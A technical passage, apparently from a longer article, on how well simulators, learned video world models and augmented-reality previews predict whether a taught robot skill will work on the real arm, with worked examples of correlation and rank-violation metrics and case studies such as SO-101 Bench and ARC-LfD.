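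3. All seven joints moved together for about 100 seconds, and the software refined the numbers for the links while keeping them close to the earlier estimates.

Torque measurements cannot determine all 98 numbers separately, because different combinations can produce the same torque. The software therefore restricted each link's mass to between 50% and 150% of its design value.

For objects, the researchers replayed recorded robot commands in the simulator under different settings to find those that made the simulated object follow the real one's path. After trying 120 candidates for a sponge in MuJoCo, they cut the error in its position from 35 to 21 millimetres. When they used the same settings in PhysX, the error in that engine rose from 25.5 to 524.6 millimetres and the robot failed to lift the sponge. They suspect that the two engines represent soft contact differently, but do not rule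 out other causes. With contact settings chosen for PhysX, the robot could lift the sponge again. The fitted friction coefficient was 1.54 in MuJoCo and 1.2 in PhysX, so it is better understood as a setting for one engine than as a property of the sponge.

A recording also has to contain events that depend on the property being estimated. Varying the kettle's simulated mass from 0.4 to 1.6 kilograms changed the error by less than 0.3 millimetres, so the recording was not enough to identify the correct mass. Similarly, if the cup never slips in the recording, the fit can establish that the grip is strong enough for that movement but not how close it is to failing.

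Yang and colleagues then tested whole tasks. For 14 pairs of a robot and a task, they ran the same policy in matching real and simulated layouts and scored the runs from 0 to 1 by the stages completed. After identification, the mean absolute gap between real and simulated scores fell by 20%, from 0.0554 to 0.0443. The gap shrank for eight pairs and stayed the same for five. It grew from 0.08 to 0.11 for the remaining pair, which tested whether a robot could pick objects by size.

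The improvement is modest, and nearly half of it comes from one task, cloth folding, where the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.03 with 30 runs in each condition. If each run were scored as a pass or a fail, that change would amount to about two runs. The gaps were small even before the improvement, none larger than about 0.11. Yang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that better physics brought the scores closer together.

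### The cost of a faithful model

Jain and colleagues' build times suggest that modeling geometry and appearance no longer takes the considerable effort and expertise that they say realistic environments traditionally required. This weakens the old complaint that somebody could test the real robot many times in the time it takes to build a faithful model. Twenty minutes of work is worthwhile if the alternative is an arm hitting an expensive fixture.

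Coding agents may reduce the work further. The agent in *Self-Building Labs* (2026) identifies laboratory equipment from photographs, searches for the product documentation and builds models without anyone drawing them by hand. *JARVIS* builds its simulated workbench from its own scans, with no modelling team. *SimEX* (2026) gives a coding agent one image of the workspace, a written description of the objects, an empty scene template and a library of ready-made shapes. The goal is a usable approximation rather than a carefully calibrated twin.

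*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a teacher needs, because its agent fits how objects make contact as well as where they are. The agent starts with existing models of the robot and the task objects, together with camera recordings and robot trajectories. It adjusts object positions and contact parameters until a recorded trajectory, replayed in MuJoCo, lines up with the real camera views. The agent then provokes failures in the simulation and practises recovering from them, which produced 25 recovery skills for four tasks. Liu and colleagues give neither a build time nor a fidelity score for the simulation, and they acknowledge that the real workstation has contact behaviour and failures that cannot all be predicted from it.

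Any teacher could easily test a simulation by replaying a demonstration that worked on the real robot. *WorldMirror* (2026), which builds digital twins from robot videos, requires that the recorded trajectory can still run in the twin without new motion planning. If a successful demonstration knocks over a simulated cup when replayed, something in the twin is wrong. A successful replay doesn't show that the twin is accurate, because a twin with too much friction would also replay the demonstration perfectly.

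Simulating contact still takes a lot of work. Yang and colleagues needed 18 recordings for each arm, plus a separate recording and search for each object, and the sponge settings failed in another engine. A simulation may also omit causes of failure that nobody thought of. Narayanan and colleagues tested their first, open-loop sewing method in digital twins and in the laboratory, but in the factory, changes in humidity made the fabric curl, which interfered with gripping and sewing. For the second installation, they added cameras and closed-loop correction. Both installations succeeded in 90% of trials, although the second handled more difficult seams.

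So the complaint is now much weaker for the elbow and the misplaced pour, which depend on geometry and, for a camera-driven policy, on images. It still applies to the slipping cup. With the arm still, a teacher could close the gripper on the cup, fill the cup with plain water and pull down on it gently with a luggage scale. In a few minutes she would know how much extra load the grip can take, and she may learn more than she would from a day of fitting friction coefficients.

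## Does success in simulation predict success on the real robot?

A simulation can match the workspace well in every layer and still wrongly predict whether a skill will work. To find out how often this happens, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on the real robot and compare the success rates. In most of these studies, they test whether the simulation ranks several policies correctly, which a laboratory needs to know when choosing between them. But the teacher with the cup has only one skill and needs to know whether it will work.

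### Measures of agreement

These studies usually report the Pearson correlation. If policy i succeeds in a fraction Sᵢ of its simulated runs and a fraction Rᵢ of its real runs, the correlation is

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²],

where S̄ and R̄ are the averages over all the policies. It equals 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

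Many studies add the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 with a simulation system called SIMPLER. It weights each ranking mistake by how much the mistake would cost. For two policies i and j, the violation V(i, j) is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if simulation and reality disagree about which is better, and 0 if they agree. The software takes the worst violation for each of the N policies and averages them:

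MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j).

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and simulated rates of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.4. The real average is 0.6 and the simulated average is about 0.683. Multiplying each policy's two deviations and adding the products gives 0.12. The squared deviations add up to 0.18 for the real rates and about 0.122 for the simulated ones, so r = 0.12/√(0.18 × 0.122), or about 0.81. The simulation ranks the second policy above the first, although the first's real success rate is 0.3 higher. This 0.3 gap is the largest violation for both policies, and the third has none, so the MMRV is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.2. Despite the correlation of about 0.81, someone who relied on this simulation would choose a policy that works 60% of the time over one that works 90% of the time.

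Neither measure detects a constant error. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the simulation adds 0.3 to each, giving 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The correlation is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0, but an operator who requires a success rate of 80% would approve the first policy, which fails four times in ten on the real robot. Neither measure can assess a single skill either, because the formula for the correlation becomes 0/0 and the MMRV is 0 whatever the simulation predicts.

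### A correct ranking with inflated scores

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) shows that ranking and accuracy can differ widely. The SO-101 is a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Hickok built a digital twin of the arm and gave it four kinds of task: putting objects in a bin, placing an object next to another, placing it between two others, and moving it in a given direction until it reaches the next object. Software scores the simulated runs, and a person scores the real ones under the same rules.

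Five systems each tried 45 layouts once in simulation and once on the real arm. Hickok reproduced each layout on the real table by projecting the outlines of the simulated objects into the overhead camera's view. Four of the systems were vision-language-action models that had learned the tasks only from simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes code to plan and place objects but leaves the grasping to Galaxea 0.5, one of the other four. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

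| System | Simulated successes | Real successes | Gap in percentage points | Layouts with the same outcome | Simulated successes that failed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent | 38 of 45 (84%) | 29 of 45 (64%) | 20 | 76% | 10 of 38 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 (67%) | 24 of 45 (53%) | 13 | 64% | 11 of 30 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11 of 45 (24%) | 31 | 56% | 17 of 25 |
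| π0.5 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 31 | 64% | 15 of 22 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 (24%) | 7 of 45 (16%) | 9 | 91% | 4 of 11 |

The order is the same in both columns of successes, so the MMRV is 0 and the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, is 1. The Pearson correlation of the success rates themselves is 0.90.

The perfect ranking was probably partly luck. The bottom two systems differ by only one success on the real robot, and the agent's lead of five successes over Galaxea 0.5 could easily be chance (p = 0.30). Hickok gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.169 for the MMRV. The Spearman correlation falls to 0.90 if the score for the four-object bin tasks includes partial progress. Hickok treats the result as evidence that the simulation ranks policies correctly, not as a precise calibration.

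The evidence that the simulation overstates success is firmer. The simulated and real outcomes differed in 67 of the 225 pairs of runs. In 57 of these, the simulated run succeeded and the real one failed, while the reverse happened in only 10. Some outcomes would differ even with a perfect simulation, because a policy that samples its actions can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. But chance alone should produce about as many differences in each direction.

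The 91% agreement for MolmoAct2 comes mostly from failures, since the policy failed the same 34 layouts in simulation and on the real robot. A simulation in which every run failed would still have agreed with the real results 84% of the time.

### Why the simulated scores were too high

Hickok offers two explanations. First, the real plastic bin is much lighter than the simulated one, so it is easier to knock aside. A run fails if the bin moves more than half an inch. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin on all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. Five of the agent's 16 real failures came from knocking the bin. Second, many of the larger objects were only 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size in the simulation, which probably made them easier to grasp and place.

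The bin accounts for only part of the gap. Across all five systems, the success rate fell from 67% in simulation to 40% in reality on the bin tasks, and from 49% to 32% on the other three tasks, which had no bin.

A change of room may account for some of the rest of the gap. Hickok ran the real arm in an environment that was absent from the training data, while the simulated runs had the standard appearance of the original setup. This was a sensible way to test whether the policies generalise, but it means the gap combines simulation errors with the difficulty of working in a new room. A twin built to match the teacher's own bench would not have the second problem.

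How well simulation predicts real success also depends on the images used in training. Hickok's four learned policies trained on simulated images, so the simulation might overstate their success on the real robot, where the camera images differ from those in training. The same simulation might understate the success of a skill that the teacher demonstrated on the real robot, because the simulated images would differ from the ones recorded in her demonstrations. In the PolaRiS experiments, simulated images lowered a policy's performance by about 25%.

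Hickok recommends reading simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones. The overall results for these five systems fit that rule but don't guarantee that it always holds. In the same study, Galaxea 0.5 did better on the real robot when placing an object between two others, succeeding on six of the nine real layouts but only five of the simulated ones.

### What a simulated success says about one skill

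The paired runs are more useful to an operator than the ranking. Together, the five systems succeeded 126 times in simulation, and in 69 of those cases (55%) they also succeeded on the real arm. Of the 99 simulated failures, 89 (90%) also failed on the real arm. In this study, failure in simulation was therefore good evidence that a system would fail on the real arm, but a system that succeeded in simulation was only slightly more likely to succeed than to fail there.

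These percentages depend on how good the policies were. The simulated run succeeded in 87% of the cases where the real run succeeded, and in 39% of the cases where the real run failed. Suppose these two rates also held for a skill that works on 90% of real layouts, which is a strong assumption. About 95% of its simulated successes would then succeed on the real robot, but so would roughly two-thirds of its simulated failures. The teacher doesn't yet know how often her skill works, so she can't tell which percentages apply to it. She needs some real trials to find out, and she can also use them to correct the simulated scores.

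It therefore makes sense for her to investigate a simulated failure. If the elbow hits the clamp in simulation, she can measure the real clearance with a ruler, and if the cup slips, she can test the grip.

Success rates can also leave out the faults she cares about. Under Hickok's rules, a run on the three placing and moving tasks fails if an object other than the target moves more than an inch. If the robot's elbow briefly strikes a clamp bolted to the table, nothing moves, so the run could still count as a success. All the simulated objects are rigid, and none of the tasks involves carrying a liquid, so a tilted cup would not affect the score either. A simulation that predicted these success rates perfectly might therefore still fail to predict the collision or the spill.

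Simulation seems better at showing which situations are difficult. In another experiment, Hickok trained one version of the policy GR00T N1.6 only on real demonstrations and tested it on the real arm, and trained another only on simulated demonstrations and tested it in the twin. The two versions attempted 906 matched episodes, covering 15 combinations of task and object type. Their success rates across the combinations had a correlation of 0.86. With objects from the training data, most failures on the placing and moving tasks were placement errors in both settings (69% real, 62% simulated). With unfamiliar kinds of object, most failures on these tasks involved a poor grasp or the wrong object (74% real, 93% simulated).

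The match was much weaker for individual episodes. The outcomes agreed in 66% of the pairs, and when both versions failed, they failed in the same way only 47% of the time. The two versions differed in training data as well as setting, and the objects were not in identical positions, so closer agreement was unlikely. Still, a teacher could reasonably use such a simulation to decide which conditions to test first on the real robot.

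### Policies trained on real demonstrations

In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested policies trained only on real demonstrations, which is closer to the teacher's situation. The tasks were packing a plush sloth into a small box, threading a rope through a clip, and pushing a T-shaped block to a target position. Soft objects are hard to simulate because they can bend in many ways.

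The researchers scanned the workspace with a phone and, as in PolaRiS, used Gaussian splatting to render it. A phone records colours differently from the robot's cameras, so they fitted a formula that converts one set of colours to the other. They modelled each soft object as many small masses connected by springs, and adjusted the springs' stiffness until the simulated object moved like the real one in a video of a person handling it. The simulated gripper holds objects by friction alone, so a grasp can slip, which would be impossible if the object were fixed to the fingers, as it often is in simulators.

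They trained four kinds of policy and tested versions saved at different stages of training. Each version attempted 20 starting layouts for the toy, 27 for the rope or 16 for the block, both in simulation and on the real robot. To see which parts of the simulation mattered, they repeated the simulated tests without the colour correction and without the fitted physics. They also built the rope and block tasks in Isaac Lab, a general-purpose simulator. The table gives the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates.

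| Simulation | Toy packing | Rope threading | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| Isaac Lab | not tested | 0.237 | 0.649 |

The fitted physics hardly mattered for block pushing, but the colours mattered a lot. The physics mattered more for toy packing. A teacher who improves the wrong part of her simulation may therefore gain very little.

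The MMRV for the complete simulation was 0.076 for the toy, 0.174 for the rope and 0.108 for the block. The simulation with the higher correlation does not always have the better MMRV. For the rope, the simulation without colour correction had a higher correlation than Isaac Lab (0.714 against 0.237) but a worse MMRV (0.343 against 0.270). Zhang and colleagues attribute Isaac Lab's relatively low MMRV to nearly all the policies doing badly in it.

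Correlations above 0.9 are strong, but the choice of policies probably raised them. Versions saved at different stages of training can differ widely in quality, and a wide spread of scores makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The individual scores are also uncertain. If a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 runs (80%), the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 56% to 94%. In a few cases, including one policy for the toy and one for the rope, the simulated success rates followed the same trend as the real ones but at a different level.

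A trend in simulated scores can still be useful to a teacher. One toy-packing policy performed best after 5,000 training steps and had become much worse by 7,000, both in simulation and in reality. Its developers could have used simulation to decide when to stop training. A teacher who adds demonstrations with the bowl in new places could also use simulation to compare the skill before and after. A constant error in the scores would not matter, because she only needs to know which version is better.

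### Agreement that does not carry over

Hickok also reports good agreement with reality for several newer simulation systems. SimFoundry, which generates simulated scenes automatically, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 over five policy architectures. PolaRiS, REALM and X2Real also had strong results in the settings where their developers validated them. Here too, agreement depends on how well the scene is modeled. Hickok cites a comparison by Verma and colleagues (2026) in which a carefully authored scene gave a correlation of 0.90 with reality, while a default reconstruction gave 0.51.

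Later tests of SIMPLER show why the qualification about validated settings matters. SIMPLER places simulated objects over a photographed background, and its developers found that its results correlated with real performance. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it again alongside two other simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. They ran five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. For each task they changed the appearance of the scene, the positions of the objects, the wording of the instruction or the object the robot had to handle.

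The average Spearman correlation with the real ranking was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. SIMPLER also had the worst average MMRV, at 0.128, compared with 0.060 for VLA-Arena and 0.030 for REALM. Its largest error came with reworded instructions, where both GR00T models ranked above π0 and π0-FAST in simulation but below both on the real robot.

This result shows that good agreement in one setting does not guarantee good agreement in another. It does not show that SIMPLER's original results were wrong, because Wang and colleagues used new tasks and newer policies, and they could not run two of the nine tasks or the unfamiliar objects in SIMPLER. With only five policies, swapping two adjacent policies in the ranking changes the Spearman correlation by 0.1, so the difference between SIMPLER and REALM equals three such swaps.

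The same simulator can predict real rankings well for one kind of change and fail for another. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one exactly (a Spearman correlation of 1) when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the scene's appearance changed. A high published correlation is therefore a reason for a teacher to try a simulator, but she would still have to test it with her own robot, objects and kind of skill.

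Wang and colleagues also checked whether each change did as much damage in simulation as in reality. For each policy they calculated

I = (best success rate − success rate with this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate),

where the best and worst rates are taken over the different kinds of change. A value of 0 marks the least harmful change and 1 the most harmful. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects were the most harmful for every policy, with an average of 1.0, and new positions came second at 0.68. REALM gave similar values of 1.0 and 0.64. In VLA-Arena, new positions scored 1.0 and unfamiliar objects only 0.30. A teacher who relied on VLA-Arena might spend her time demonstrating new bowl positions when a new type of cup was the greater problem.

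Retraining the policies on a few demonstrations made in REALM raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulation matched the real effects of different changes less well than with no retraining, perhaps because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulated tasks. Retraining also made some policies less successful at some tasks, such as stacking a cube. Wang and colleagues regard retraining as a way to calibrate the test, which makes sense for comparing policies. But it raises the same problem for approving a skill as the retraining in PolaRiS, because the tested version is no longer the one the teacher taught.

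### Learned video models as simulators

All the simulators so far contain shapes and physical rules that somebody has specified or fitted. A world model in the sense used here is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after a given action. If it predicts camera images, it can replace the simulator:

1. The network receives recent camera images of the scene.
2. The policy reads the same images and outputs a chunk of actions.
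3. The network generates the images that the cameras would record if the robot carried out those actions.
4. The policy reads the generated images and outputs the next chunk, and the cycle repeats.

A person or a program then judges from the generated video whether the task succeeded. Nobody has to model the clamp or measure a friction coefficient. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to Google's robot policies with Veo, a video generation model.

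A world model's video may look convincing even if its ending is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested this by altering successful demonstrations. They left the first part of each motion unchanged, then introduced an error, such as a weak grip, a tilted wrist or an early release. They ran each altered motion in a conventional simulator or on a real arm to see whether it failed, and compared the outcome with the world model's prediction.

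One of the models, Cosmos Policy, predicts future images and a value for each sequence of actions. Xu and colleagues counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. On one set of simulated tasks, the released model predicted success for 79% of 484 failed motions. The value averaged 0.601 for failed motions and 0.603 for successful ones, so it was practically useless for telling them apart.

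On another set of tasks, the same model predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it also predicted failure for 99.7% of the successful motions. A teacher who tests a world model only on bad motions could mistake a general tendency to predict failure for accuracy, so she also has to include motions that work.

The problem may come from training mainly on successful demonstrations. Suppose the training data contains only one action, a = π(x), for each situation x. Then for any model f(x, a) that predicts the outcome from the situation and the action, the model h(x) = f(x, π(x)) ignores the action and fits the data equally well. The misplaced pour came from the same kind of gap in the demonstrations.

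Adding a failed action from the same situation changes this. A model that ignores the action must give the successful and the failed attempt the same probability of success. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, its best prediction is 50% for both, for a total penalty of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, per pair. A model that takes the action into account can bring the penalty close to zero. Xu and colleagues point out that this argument shows only that a model could fit the data while ignoring actions, not that any particular network does.

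They then retrained the models on altered demonstrations, both failed and successful. The share of the 484 failures that Cosmos Policy predicted as successes fell to between 30% and 43% in four separately retrained versions. However, the main version predicted failure for 38% of successful motions, compared with 31% after the same amount of retraining on ordinary data.

The improvement also varied with the type of error. For weak grips, the probability that the model gave a random successful motion a higher value than a random failed one rose from 0.45 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. For slips while carrying an object, it barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.70, though the test included only 12 such failures. For a tilted wrist, it rose from 0.41 to 0.72. But the model then predicted failure for 68% of the successful motions with a tilted wrist, up from 35%, so a teacher worried about a tilted cup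 would get many false alarms.

Xu and colleagues found the same bias toward predicting success on a real arm that picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They used Ctrl-World, a video model, and first adapted it to the scene with successful demonstrations. They compared each predicted final image with recordings of a real success and a real failure. For 65 of 71 failed motions, the prediction was closer to the success.

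That comparison uses a numerical distance between images, which does not always match human judgement. In a separate test with 15 failed motions, the distance measure classified 13 of the adapted model's predicted videos as successes. A majority of three human raters did so for 8, still more than half. After the model was retrained with failures, the counts fell to 6 for the distance measure and 0 for the raters.

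These tests cover individual motions, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether the models rank policies correctly. A world model that overstates every policy's success by the same amount could still rank them correctly. But if its predictions hardly depend on the robot's actions, it cannot rank them, because a good and a bad policy will produce much the same video from the same starting scene.

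Video also omits some of what the teacher needs to know. A camera cannot measure how hard the fingers press, and a slightly wet cup may look the same as a dry one. A world model can learn from training data that similar cups usually stay in the grip, but the images alone don't show that this cup is slightly too heavy for this grip.

Retraining may not be practical for a teacher either. Improvements on the cup task did not clearly carry over to picking up a cube, so a new task may need its own examples of failure. Xu and colleagues collected 107 failed runs on the real arm for the cup task. A teacher could do the same with a plastic cup and cold water, but if the liquid were corrosive, she would be trying to avoid those failures.

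## How does a preview in the real workspace work?

A simulator needs a copy of the workspace, whether somebody builds it or a network learns it from video. An AR preview draws only the robot's motion and uses the real table, clamp and bowl as the scene. If the teacher sees the virtual elbow pass through the real clamp, the real elbow would probably hit it.

Luebbers and colleagues made this case for taught skills in 2021, arguing that checking a skill in simulation requires a high-fidelity model of the surroundings, which may be hard to obtain. Diehl and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that a preview avoids the need for such a model. PolaRiS has since weakened the argument that models are hard to obtain, but a preview also uses the real scene, which can't go out of date. If a colleague bolted on a taller clamp this morning, the teacher will see it during the preview.

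*Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017) describes an experiment that used both a monitor and the HoloLens, Microsoft's AR headset. On the monitor, the researchers had to show the robot's surroundings as a cloud of points from a depth camera. In the headset, they drew only the arm, because the participants could already see the room.

In exchange, the operator, rather than software, has to check for collisions by comparing the virtual arm with the real objects by eye. She also sees only geometry, since an animated cup has no weight and cannot slip.

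### From the learned skill to a virtual arm

To draw the arm, the software needs every joint angle at every moment. A stored trajectory already contains them, and a keyframe model provides them once the software has sampled poses from it. But a policy supplies only its next chunk of actions.

Some skills store only the gripper's path, so the software has to find joint angles that put the gripper in each position, a calculation called inverse kinematics. In *Rampa* (Dogangun, Bahar and colleagues, 2025), the user draws the gripper's path in the air with one hand. The system records the hand's position every 200 milliseconds, computes the joint angles, and shows a virtual arm performing the motion. Because the elbow of a seven-joint arm can move while the gripper stays still, the preview and the robot must use the same set of angles, or the virtual elbow may clear the clamp while the real one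 hits it.

A preview can show exactly what the robot will receive. In *ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025), a motion planner computes a path, a virtual arm moves along it, and pressing a button then sends that same path to the robot's controller.

Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *ROS2MR*, set out the steps between a planned path and a headset:

1. A helper program exports the path as a list of joint angles, each with the time at which the arm should reach it. It refuses to join two segments if any joint angle differs by more than 0.0001 radians where they meet.
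2. A converter matches each joint to the virtual arm's joint by name and rejects a file whose times do not increase.
3. The converter calculates joint angles for 30 frames per second.
4. It treats the gripper separately, keeping it open or closed until the next command.
5. The headset loads the result and plays it on a virtual arm, which the user can view from any side.

The third step can change the motion. If the path includes joint speeds, the converter fits a cubic curve between each pair of points. For angles qᵢ and qᵢ₊₁, speeds vᵢ and vᵢ₊₁, and a time gap Δt, the angle at a fraction s of the gap is

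q = (2s³ − 3s² + 1)qᵢ + (s³ − 2s² + s)Δt·vᵢ + (3s² − 2s³)qᵢ₊₁ + (s³ − s²)Δt·vᵢ₊₁.

Without speeds, it uses a straight line, q = (1 − s)qᵢ + s·qᵢ₊₁. Suppose a joint turns 40 degrees in one second, starting and ending at rest. After a quarter of a second, the curve gives 6.25 degrees and the straight line gives 10. If only that joint moves, the virtual arm follows the right path with the wrong timing. If several joints speed up and slow down at different times, the path also changes.

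Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues found in tests that the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 0.00003 degrees when the file included speeds. With widely spaced points and no speeds, the error was 0.85 degrees, which moves a point 60 cm from the joint's axis by about 9 mm. That would use up nearly all of a planned 1 cm clearance.

### Lining up the virtual arm with the real one

The robot measures positions from its own base, while the headset measures them from an origin of its own. Registration aligns the two sets of coordinates. It finds a rotation R and a shift t such that a point p in the robot's coordinates appears at

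p′ = Rp + t

in the headset's. After that, the headset only has to keep track of its own position in the room. The HoloLens does this with motion sensors, four mapping cameras and a depth camera, according to Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Interactive Robot Knowledge Patching using Augmented Reality*.

The simplest method is to align the virtual arm by hand. *Online and Offline Robot Programming via Augmented Reality Workspaces* (Thoo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) describes a phone and tablet app that detects flat surfaces. The user picks a spot on one of them, and a virtual arm appears there. She then slides it along two axes and turns it with a ring until it lines up with the real arm. In *EVE* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the user taps the screen to choose a spot, and a green cylinder appears there so that she can change the spot before the arm appears.

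The app of Thoo and colleagues can also use a marker, a picture that the camera recognises and whose position and angle it can measure. Somebody has to measure once where the marker is relative to the robot's base. The software then multiplies the two transformations, each of which combines a rotation and a shift:

T(headset ← base) = T(headset ← marker) × T(marker ← base).

Liu and colleagues showed the marker on the robot's screen. The graphics stayed in place when the user walked behind the robot and the marker went out of view. PHIL, the system in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), uses a QR code.

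Dogangun and colleagues use the headset's hand controller, whose position the headset already tracks. The user puts the controller in a 3D-printed holder on the robot's base, and the virtual arm jumps to a fixed offset from it. In ten trials, the robot ended up about 2 cm from its target on average.

In *Adapting the Human* (Puljiz, 2024), the user places a virtual robot roughly over the real one, and the software corrects the placement by fitting a model of the robot to the headset's three-dimensional map of the room. It uses the iterative closest point method, which pairs each point on the model with the nearest point in the map, moves the model to bring the pairs closer together, and repeats. Puljiz found that the result tolerated errors in how the user had turned the virtual robot. A fully automatic version finds the robot in the map without an initial placement from the user.

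### ARC-LfD: checking and repairing a keyframe skill

ARC-LfD, a system by Luebbers and colleagues, lets a teacher inspect a keyframe skill in the workspace and repair it without demonstrating again. It extends an algorithm in which the teacher guides the arm while speaking rules, called constraints, such as "keep the cup upright until it is over the bowl".

People never demonstrate a task twice at the same speed, so the software first aligns the recordings through dynamic time warping. For two recordings x and y, it computes

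D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)},

where D(i, j) is the smallest total mismatch from pairing the first i points of x with the first j points of y. The three options let either recording wait while the other moves on, or let both advance. Tracing the cheapest route back through the table shows which moments correspond.

The software then combines the constraints with a logical AND, so it keeps a constraint at a given moment only if that constraint applied then in every demonstration. If the teacher forgets to mention the upright cup in one of eight demonstrations, the software drops the rule. ARC-LfD reduces this problem by letting her add the rule afterwards.

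To fit a distribution to each keyframe, Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, in *Augmented Reality Interface for Constrained Learning from Demonstration*, an earlier description of the project, use kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve K on each of the n recorded points and averages them:

p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ).

When the software discards redundant keyframes, it always keeps those where the set of constraints changes, such as the moment when the cup is allowed to start tilting.

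Every constraint is Boolean, meaning that a pose either satisfies it or doesn't. ARC-LfD has three types:

- A height constraint keeps the gripper above or below a plane, so that z ≥ h or z ≤ h.
- An orientation constraint keeps the gripper's rotation about each axis within a permitted angle of a reference.
- An over-under constraint keeps the gripper above a target and within a radius r of it, so that (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² ≤ r².

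To apply the constraints, the software uses rejection sampling. It draws a pose from the keyframe's distribution, discards it if it breaks a constraint, and repeats until it has enough valid poses. It then fits a new distribution to the poses it kept. Suppose the cup's tilt in one keyframe follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the teacher allows 2 degrees either way. About 31% of the draws comply, so the software needs roughly three draws for each pose it keeps.

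This works only if the demonstrations contain suitable poses. Suppose the pouring position varied sideways across the demonstrations with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and the bowl then moves 15 cm to the side. If the gripper has to be within 4 cm of the bowl's new centre, only about one sampled pose in 8,000 will be close enough, even if it is right in every other direction. Luebbers and colleagues therefore say that the demonstrations must vary enough for the skill to adapt to a changed task.

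In the HoloLens, the teacher sees one virtual gripper for each keyframe, in a pose drawn at random from that keyframe's distribution. The grippers fade from green to grey in the order the robot will reach them, and any that break a constraint turn bright red. If she selects a gripper, its constraints appear in translucent purple: a plane for height, a cone and fan for orientation, and a cylinder for over-under.

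To add a constraint, she pinches her fingers to choose a type from a menu floating above the robot. She adjusts its shape against the real objects, for example by putting the cylinder over the bowl, and chooses the keyframes it applies to. She then sends it to the learning software, which rebuilds the skill and shows her the new grippers. She can repeat this until she is satisfied, then let the robot run the skill.

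Luebbers and colleagues tried the system on three tasks, each taught to a Sawyer arm through eight hand-guided demonstrations:

- In the first, the robot placed a rectangular object in a crate with very little room to spare. The crate was horizontal in one setup and vertical in the other, and an orientation constraint on the last keyframes matched the object to each.
- In the second, it carried an object across a table. The researchers then stacked foam blocks halfway across, and a height constraint raised the path over them.
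- In the third, it poured from a cup into a bowl at the front of the table and then at the back, with an over-under constraint marking where to start pouring.

The robot completed all three tasks in both setups. Viewing a skill, creating and applying a constraint, relearning, and approving the result took 120 seconds on average.

The only user was a member of the research team, so the two-minute figure may not hold for a nurse or a machinist. The earlier paper had proposed a proper comparison, in which participants would repair a faulty skill using only spoken descriptions of the constraints, a flat screen or the headset. The case studies instead show that someone who knows what is wrong can fix it quickly, but they did not test whether a teacher who doesn't know would notice the fault.

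The repairs also have limits for the teacher with the cup. An orientation constraint deals directly with tilted poses. The over-under constraint corrects the misplaced pour, but it marks a place on the table rather than the bowl, so she has to move the cylinder whenever the bowl moves. The height constraint lifts the gripper over the clamp but doesn't control the elbow, which she can't see either because the display shows only grippers.

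### What to draw, and on what display

Later designers made different choices about how much of the robot to show.

| System | Display | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-LfD (Luebbers and colleagues) | HoloLens | One gripper per keyframe, with violations in red |
| Thoo and colleagues | Phone or tablet | Transparent grippers joined by a yellow curve, and a virtual arm |
| EVE (Wang and colleagues) | Phone or tablet | The gripper's path as a line, and a replay by a transparent arm |
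| RAMPA (Dogangun and colleagues) | Quest 3 headset | An animated arm that the user can pause and rewind |
| ERUPT (Ngui and colleagues) | Quest 3 headset | An animated arm between a green start pose and an orange goal pose |
| ROS2MR (Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues) | Quest 3 or Vision Pro headset | An animated arm with playback controls and joint readings |
| PHIL (Jiang and colleagues) | Quest 3 headset | Trails of the two fingertips over the next 1.5 seconds |

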